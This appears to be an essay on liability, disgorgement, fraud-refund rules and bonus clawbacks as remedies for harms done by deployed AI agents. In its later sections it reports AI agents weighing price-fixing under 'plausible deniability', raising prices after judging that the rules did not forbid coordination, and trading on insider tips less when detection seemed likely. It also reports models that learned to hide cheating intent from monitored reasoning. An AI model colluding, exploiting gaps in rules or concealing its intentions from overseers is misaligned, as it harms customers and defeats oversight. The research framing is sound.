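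They also worked out an example with a million people, each of whom could do something that benefits them and harms somebody else. The gains and harms ranged independently from $1 to $100. If only the people whose gain exceeded the harm acted, society would be $16.665m better off. When courts could be wrong by up to $1 in either direction, liability based on gain reduced that benefit by 32%, to $11.270m, while liability based on harm reduced it by less than 1%. Even when courts' errors in measuring harm were as large as $25, harm-based liability reduced the benefit by only 4%.

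The model assumes that the act is certain to cause harm. Polinsky and Shavell point out that gain-based liability does worse when it isn't. If an act earns $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm, liability for the gain costs $50 on average and liability for the harm costs $250. Careless deployment of an agent is usually like this, because the deployer saves money every day by monitoring the agent badly, but the agent does no harm on most days.

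The model's other important assumption is that courts overestimate harm as often as they underestimate it. That is doubtful when small losses are spread across many people, because most of those people never file a claim.

### Where disgorgement deters better

The trading agent made $2m at 40 cents a trade. Liability based on harm would cost its deployer almost nothing, because nobody will sue over 40 cents, but the deployer's brokerage records show its gain.

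Disgorgement also works better against deliberate wrongs. If a manager told the phone company's agent to lie, the company could have avoided the wrong for free by not giving the instruction. If regulators always catch such lies, taking the profit leaves a lying company no better off than an honest one, and legal costs leave it worse off. If they catch only one in four, disgorgement still isn't enough, and the regulator would need to add a fine of more than $3m.

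There is also a moral objection to relying on compensation here. Polinsky and Shavell count the wrongdoer's gain as a benefit to society. This makes sense for the profit of a factory that pollutes while making something useful, but much less for profit from a lie. Taking any profit left after compensation would meet this objection.

One compromise they suggest is to charge the gain plus a margin large enough to cover likely errors, which for the phone company would have to be more than 30%. These sums would often be smaller than full compensation and so cheaper to litigate. They cite a study that found that injury lawsuits not involving car accidents cost nearly a dollar in legal expenses for every dollar of liability.

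### Deployers with little to lose

These remedies have less effect on a company that cannot pay its victims in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. He would be liable for $100,000 but can lose only $30,000, so he takes too little care and is too willing to do risky things.

The problem is worse if a company's owners can take the profits out. Suppose the phone company has $1.0m of other assets and its owners withdraw the $1.0m from the lie as it arrives. If they skip monitoring, they lose the company and keep $1.0m. If they pay for monitoring, they have a company worth $700,000. Monitoring is worthwhile for them only if the company has more than $1.3m to lose. But if a court can recover the withdrawn profit, skipping monitoring leaves them with $650,000 in total, so they will monitor. This is a strong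 argument for restitution from owners, even though disgorgement is usually the weaker deterrent.

Multiplying the damages deters a company only if it has enough assets to lose. If a phone company with $2m expects regulators to catch one lie in four, it can skip monitoring and have $3m three times out of four and nothing when it is caught, an average of $2.25m. With monitoring it has $1.7m. The threat of a $5.4m bill persuades only companies with more than about $4.2m to monitor. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* criticises economists for treating wrongdoers who escape and wrongdoers who can't pay as the same problem. The distinction matters here because larger damages make up for poor detection but do nothing to a company that is already bankrupt.

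Shavell found that negligence rules suffer less from this problem than strict liability does. Suppose a start-up has $100,000 and its agent has a 10% chance of causing a $1m loss. Safeguards costing $8,000 would cut the chance to 5%, which saves $50,000 on average. Under strict liability, the start-up loses $10,000 on average without the safeguards and $12,600 with them, because it pays the $8,000 and still has a 5% chance of losing its remaining $92,000. Under negligence, a start-up that buys the safeguards owes nothing if the agent fails anyway, so it buys them, paying $8,000 to avoid an average loss of $10,000.

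The disadvantage is that victims of a careful start-up get nothing, so a fund or insurance would have to compensate them. Requiring every deployer to hold large assets would avoid that, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that it can shut out small companies whose activities are worthwhile.

### Deterring useful agents

Suppose a travel company's booking agent earns it $500,000 a year and saves customers $3m, but makes mistakes that cost them $100,000. If the company compensates them, it still makes $400,000 and keeps the agent. If a court instead takes all the agent's earnings whenever it makes a mistake, the company has no reason to run it, and customers lose the $3m in savings. Polinsky and Shavell identify this as a second fault of gain-based liability when it applies without proof of negligence.

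Multiplied damages can also lead a company to shut down its agent. In the booking example, six times the loss would be $600,000, and the company would stop using the agent. Customers notice nearly every wrong booking, so a multiplier isn't needed to make up for undetected ones. Courts should reserve multipliers for wrongs that are easy to hide, such as invented quotes.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. He expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing anyway, as it has in computer security. Haykel describes an approach more generous to companies, in which they get immunity from lawsuits in exchange for outside audits and public disclosure. This resembles a negligence rule with the precautions specified in advance. It would work for the phone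 company if the audit checked what the agent told customers, but if the audit checked only data security, the company would be immune even when the agent lied to them.

Customers can also punish a deployer without going to court. In April 2025 the support chatbot at Cursor, the maker of the coding tool in the PocketOS case, told users about a nonexistent policy that limited each subscription to one device. According to Haykel, many users cancelled, and Cursor apologised, paid refunds and promised to label replies written by AI. Cursor's users could easily check the claim and leave, an advantage the phone company's customers lacked because they believed their old plan was gone.

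### Refunds for fraud victims in Britain

No country has required deployers to compensate victims of AI agents for long enough to measure the effect. The closest large test is probably Britain's rule on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer, for example by posing as a builder whose bank details have changed. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of this fraud. Victims can claim up to £85,000, and the firm may deduct £100. It can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

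The sending and receiving banks each pay half of the reimbursement. The rule replaced a voluntary code, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) describes the shared cost as one of the main changes. Sharing the cost gave banks a reason to care about accounts that criminals open to receive stolen money.

An evaluation that the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics came out on 1 July 2026. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* attributes a fall in losses of about 21%, or £73m a year, to the refund rule. There were also nearly 35,000 fewer scams a year. The reimbursement rate across all claims, including those outside the rule, rose from 54% to 65%, and firms refunded 97% of the claims the rule covered. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation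 of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that banks had been strengthening controls since 2023, and that the refund rule was a significant reason but not the only one.

The firms with the most fraud before the reimbursement rule improved the most. In *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator took this as a sign that the incentives were working. That is plausible, but firms with an unusually bad year tend to improve the next year whatever the rules are. Losses were also falling before the rule. They were £145m in the first half of 2024, down 18%, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026).

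Later figures from the banks' trade body, UK Finance, look much worse. Losses from this type of fraud reached £316m in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). That is 22%, or about £57m, more than a year earlier, and a faster rate than the £73m a year that the rule supposedly saved.

The two findings can both be true. The evaluation estimated the rule's effect on transfers over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant payments, while UK Finance's total covers more kinds of payment. Fraud can also rise for other reasons even while a rule reduces it. UK Finance argues that the evaluation undercounted romance and investment scams, which victims often report late. Victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realise they are being scammed. This criticism is fair, so the 21% is probably too high, though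 that doesn't show the rule had no effect.

The evaluation found no evidence of firms leaving the market or of significant moral hazard, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026). Critics of the rule had feared moral hazard, in which customers take less care because they know their bank will pay. In data up to March 2026, the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) saw no sign that people had become much less cautious. Firms had refunded 88% of the money lost in 18 months, or £316m. They closed about 58,400 claims in the first quarter of 2026, 5% more than in the previous quarter but 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025.

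One feature of the scheme that matters for AI agents is the even split. If the sending bank could prevent a £1,000 scam by spending £600, the spending would be worthwhile overall, but the bank won't do it because it would save only its £500 share. A fixed split between developers and deployers would similarly discourage precautions that only one of them can take.

The other is that some companies pay nothing. Two-thirds of these scams begin on technology platforms, according to UK Finance figures in Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). UK Finance wants tougher obligations for those companies, which would benefit its own members. But it has a point, because a platform can earn money from a fake investment advertisement and leave the refund to the banks. An AI developer whose contract passes every loss to deployers is in a similar position.

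### Clawing back executives' pay

Individual employees make the phone company's decisions. Its sales director chose the agent's target, decided against monitoring, and received a $100,000 bonus for the extra sales. She may have left with the money by the time the company compensates anyone.

Many companies can take such bonuses back, and American listed companies must in some cases. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2022, a company that corrects its accounts must recover any executive bonuses from the previous three years that depended on the incorrect figures, even if the executive was not at fault. The company may not reimburse the executive for the loss.

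Researchers have mostly studied the years before that rule, when companies chose whether to have a clawback policy. In 2013 Ed deHaan, Frank Hodge and Terry Shevlin compared adopters with similar companies and found that adopters later had fewer accounting corrections. The clawbacks may not explain the difference, because boards that adopt them may be stricter in other ways too.

Two studies from 2015 suggest other explanations. Lilian Chan and colleagues found that executives subject to clawbacks manipulated their accounts less but the business itself more, for example by cutting research spending to reach a profit target. The clawbacks covered accounting errors but not bad decisions. In an experiment with financial executives, Jonathan Pyzoha found that a clawback could make them less willing to correct past accounts when more of their pay was at stake. Fewer corrections may therefore partly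 mean that fewer executives admit mistakes.

This suggests that a deployer should base the clawback of a sales director's bonus on what customers lost, and have someone else decide whether the agent lied. If she loses her bonus only when she reports a problem, she will report fewer problems.

Recovering her bonus is also disgorgement, applied to one person, so it has the same weakness. If the $300,000 for monitoring comes out of her department's profit and her bonus is 10% of that profit, monitoring costs her $30,000, while a clawback can at most take back her bonus. The company could solve this by paying for monitoring from a central budget or by making monitoring a condition of any bonus.

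### Whether penalties reach the agent

An AI agent has no savings to lose and has usually finished its task long before a court makes an order. A remedy can therefore affect the agent only through its training, instructions or expectations.

Andon Labs' vending machine tests give some evidence about those expectations. When Claude Opus 4.8 turned down unethical options, it seemed to do so because it feared bad consequences, which *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) summed up as "Scared of getting caught". In one case the model skipped a price-fixing deal because it was "risky and probably against the rules". In another, it noted that competitors could report it for unfair behaviour, decided that the rules did not list price coordination, and raised its main drinks prices by about 34%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had explained its refusals in terms of ethics and integrity,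 according to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*.

In one run reported by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing early on as illegal and unethical, but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It reasoned that, at worst, its rival would ignore the proposal.

If models do reason this way, penalties could restrain them, but only where they expect to be watched. A model that refuses for fear of penalties might behave differently in an unmonitored procurement chat, while one that refuses on principle should not. The evidence is limited because, as Andon Labs points out, Opus 4.8 often knows it is in a simulation and sometimes wonders what punishments the simulation contains.

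In a 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-4 a simulated portfolio and an illegal insider tip, then varied the apparent risk of getting caught. The model traded on the tip less often when that risk seemed higher. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the scenario threatened punishment for the trade, not the return of the profit.

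No published experiment seems to have told agents that somebody will take back their gains. The vending test would suit one well. Researchers could run the same model under four sets of instructions:

- The agent hears nothing about penalties.
- An auditor will find every false statement to a supplier and deduct what it saved.
- The auditor will find one false statement in four and deduct what it saved.
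- The auditor will find one in four and deduct six times what it saved.

An agent that calculates like the phone company would lie freely under the third set and stop under the fourth, where each lie loses money on average. Under the second, it would gain nothing by lying, so the result would show whether it lies without an incentive. If it lied equally often under all four, threats in its instructions would have no effect, and the deployer would have to rely on training or on blocking the lies. Researchers should also count how often the agent hides evidence, since it could do so more as penalties rise.

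Training brings a similar danger, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers a penalty, as the executives did when they resisted correcting their accounts. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning openly about cheating on coding tasks taught it to leave its intentions out of its reasoning, while it often went on cheating.

### Putting the clawback into the agent's target

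The phone company rewarded its agent for conversations that led to bigger bills and deducted nothing when the sale was dishonest. A better reward would subtract a penalty for lying, and the size of that penalty matters as much as it does for penalties on companies.

Suppose 10% of customers switch after an honest offer and 20% switch after the false message, and each switch earns the company $25. An honest conversation is then worth $2.50 on average and a dishonest one $5.00. The company checks a random 5% of conversations. If it only cancels the credit for dishonest sales it finds, a dishonest conversation still scores $4.75 on average. To make lying score less than honesty, the company must instead deduct more than $50 for every false message it finds, whether or not the customer switched. At $100, a dishonest conversation scores zero on average.

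The checks would take fairly little time. Checking 5% of 200,000 conversations means reading 10,000, which would take 500 hours at three minutes each. Mistakes by the checkers wouldn't matter much. If they wrongly flagged 1% of the honest conversations they read, the average honest score would fall by only five cents.

How the company uses the score depends on how it built the agent. If it trains the agent by reinforcement learning, it can apply the deduction to the conversation that contained the lie, even if the complaint arrives six weeks later. If it rents a model that it can't train, it can use the adjusted score to choose between models or sets of instructions. Telling the agent about the deduction might also help, but that depends on how agents respond to such threats, which is untested.

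TechRepublic recommends that any instruction to maximise profit come with explicit limits, such as bans on making false claims to the other side or refusing valid refunds. It cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test of AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. It also recommends human review of refund denials and supplier negotiations above a set value.

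The deduction should depend on the refunds that checkers estimate the company owes, not on the refunds the agent pays. An agent that loses points for every refund it pays will learn to ignore emailed refund requests.
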